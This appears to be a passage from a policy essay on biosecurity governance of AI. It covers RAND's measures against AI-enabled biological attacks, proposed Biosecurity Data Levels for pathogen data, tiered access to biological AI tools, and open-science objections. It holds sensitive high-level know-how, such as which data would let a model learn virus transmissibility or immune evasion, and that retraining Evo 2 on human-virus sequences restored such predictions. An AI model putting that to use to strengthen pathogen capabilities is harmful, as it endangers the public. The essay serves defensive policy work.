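Doctors can count how many people a virus infects and kills, but a new AI model has no such record, so examiners would have to infer its danger from tests. Such testing may be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their actions are harder to explain. A danger rating could also become outdated when someone connects the model to new tools.

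Supporters can answer that the select agent list also relies on judgment and has needed correcting, as when Congress had to restore ricin to the legal definition. Even a rough common scale would make it harder for a company to choose one that suits it. But criminal penalties require more precision than safety inspections, so uncertain ratings are better suited to supervising twelve developers than to prosecuting someone for possessing a file.

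Very few people need plague bacteria, while millions use the same AI model for letters, homework and accounts. Mistakenly restricting a model would therefore do much more damage than mistakenly restricting a pathogen, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 showed. The usual proposal is to restrict only the model's dangerous capabilities. That may be practical for detailed questions about viruses, but it is less practical for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary coding.

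Foreign models are a more serious difficulty. RAND (2026) identified nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks and found that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Pathogens also exist abroad, and few people think that makes American laboratory controls pointless. But an attacker has to obtain a foreign virus and bring it into the country, while he can download a foreign model at home.

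RAND proposes combining nine measures. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, one expands screening by suppliers of biological materials, three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks, and two detect misuse. RAND expects limits on access to work better against a lone person with few resources than against a state or a well-funded group, which supports access controls on AI for only part of the threat.

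No one has shown that the pathogen rules prevented an attack, but that uncertainty is easier to accept when the rules burden about 9,000 people.

### Data that could train a dangerous model

AI access controls and pathogen controls overlap for biological AI tools, which scientists train on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. Such a tool might predict a protein's shape or propose changes to a virus. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says she is concerned about these specialised models, not off-the-shelf ChatGPT or Claude. The specialised models are used mostly by researchers, so checking each user is far more practical than checking every chatbot user.

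One way to control these tools is to control the data they learn from, as Pannu and others proposed in *Science* in February 2026. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them. The levels are named after biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

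| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs, download limits and a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
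| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

Mara, the vaccine researcher, might produce data at several levels. The plain genome sequence of a virus that infects people would be BDL-1. Measurements of how well human antibodies bind to the virus would probably be BDL-3. If she found that a mutation helped a potential pandemic virus escape those antibodies better than any natural strain, that result could be BDL-4.

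At the top two levels, other scientists would send their programs to a trusted research environment instead of receiving a copy of her data. This secure system would run the programs and check the results before releasing them. It would also stop the scientists from taking away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already study patient records this way, though rarely for large-scale AI training.

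Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a model can do. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants, and the model did poorly at predicting the effects of changes to human viruses. But when researchers later retrained Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would evade immunity.

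That result supports a control on data, because an open model's developer can't prevent others from retraining it. It also shows the control's limits, because much of the sequence data is already public. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, thinks trying to remove that data would probably be futile and could harm public health. The proposal therefore covers only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow or spread. If future models need only sequences, restricting new laboratory measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision.

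Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the federal policy on DNA orders, the rules would also bind privately funded scientists. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a virus causing a significant outbreak. Vaccine developers need those data quickly, but an attacker might need them too, and someone would have to decide within days when the exemption begins.

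### Managed access to the tools

NTI's proposal applies to the finished tool. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe four levels of risk:

- Level 1 includes a model that predicts whether proteins will interact. Anyone could download it.
- Level 2 includes a general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory. To download it, people would need a link to a relevant institution or group.
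- Level 3 includes a model that designs a gene-therapy virus to evade the immune system. People would also have to prove their identity, show that they belonged to the scientific community and have a reason to use it.
- Level 4 includes a model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments. People would need a specific project, which the provider would confirm through grant documents or a colleague.

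If the developer hosts a tool, and so can monitor its use, users need to pass only the checks for downloading a tool one level lower. Anyone could use a hosted level 2 tool, for example. At levels 3 and 4, a licence would forbid people who download a model from sharing it, but one person who ignored the licence could make the model permanently public. The case for hosting is therefore strongest at these levels.

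*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives another reason to check users, arguing that filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. It proposes three tiers of user verification, drawing on banks' checks against money laundering. Checking users avoids the need to predict what a sequence will do, but insiders remain a problem.

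CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and AI tools on its pandemic preparedness platform.

### Objections from open science

Scientists share data and models so that others can check and build on them. Most journals and many funders require this, and several people Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. A reviewer can test a hosted tool's answers but can't fully examine how it works. Carter and Butchello therefore want providers to treat peer review and replication as good reasons for full access, even to risky tools.

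Restricting data may also make useful models worse. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems use all available data. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that scientists could release some models more freely if potential attackers lacked the data to retrain them. This would benefit open science, but the control would have to hold in every country with a major biological laboratory, since data leaked in one would be available in all of them.

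Checks on legitimacy tend to favour well-known universities over new institutions and those in poorer countries. Hosting can reduce this inequality, because scientists without a powerful computer can use a hosted tool but may not be able to run a downloaded one, though it doesn't help those whom the provider refuses to approve. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests.

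Academic developers have little reason to take on this work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, explains that those committees took years to give credit for open-source software and that most would not give similar credit for a restricted release. The developer would also have to maintain a hosted service long after the grant ended. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing for these services. That would cover much of the cost but would not help a young scientist get tenure.
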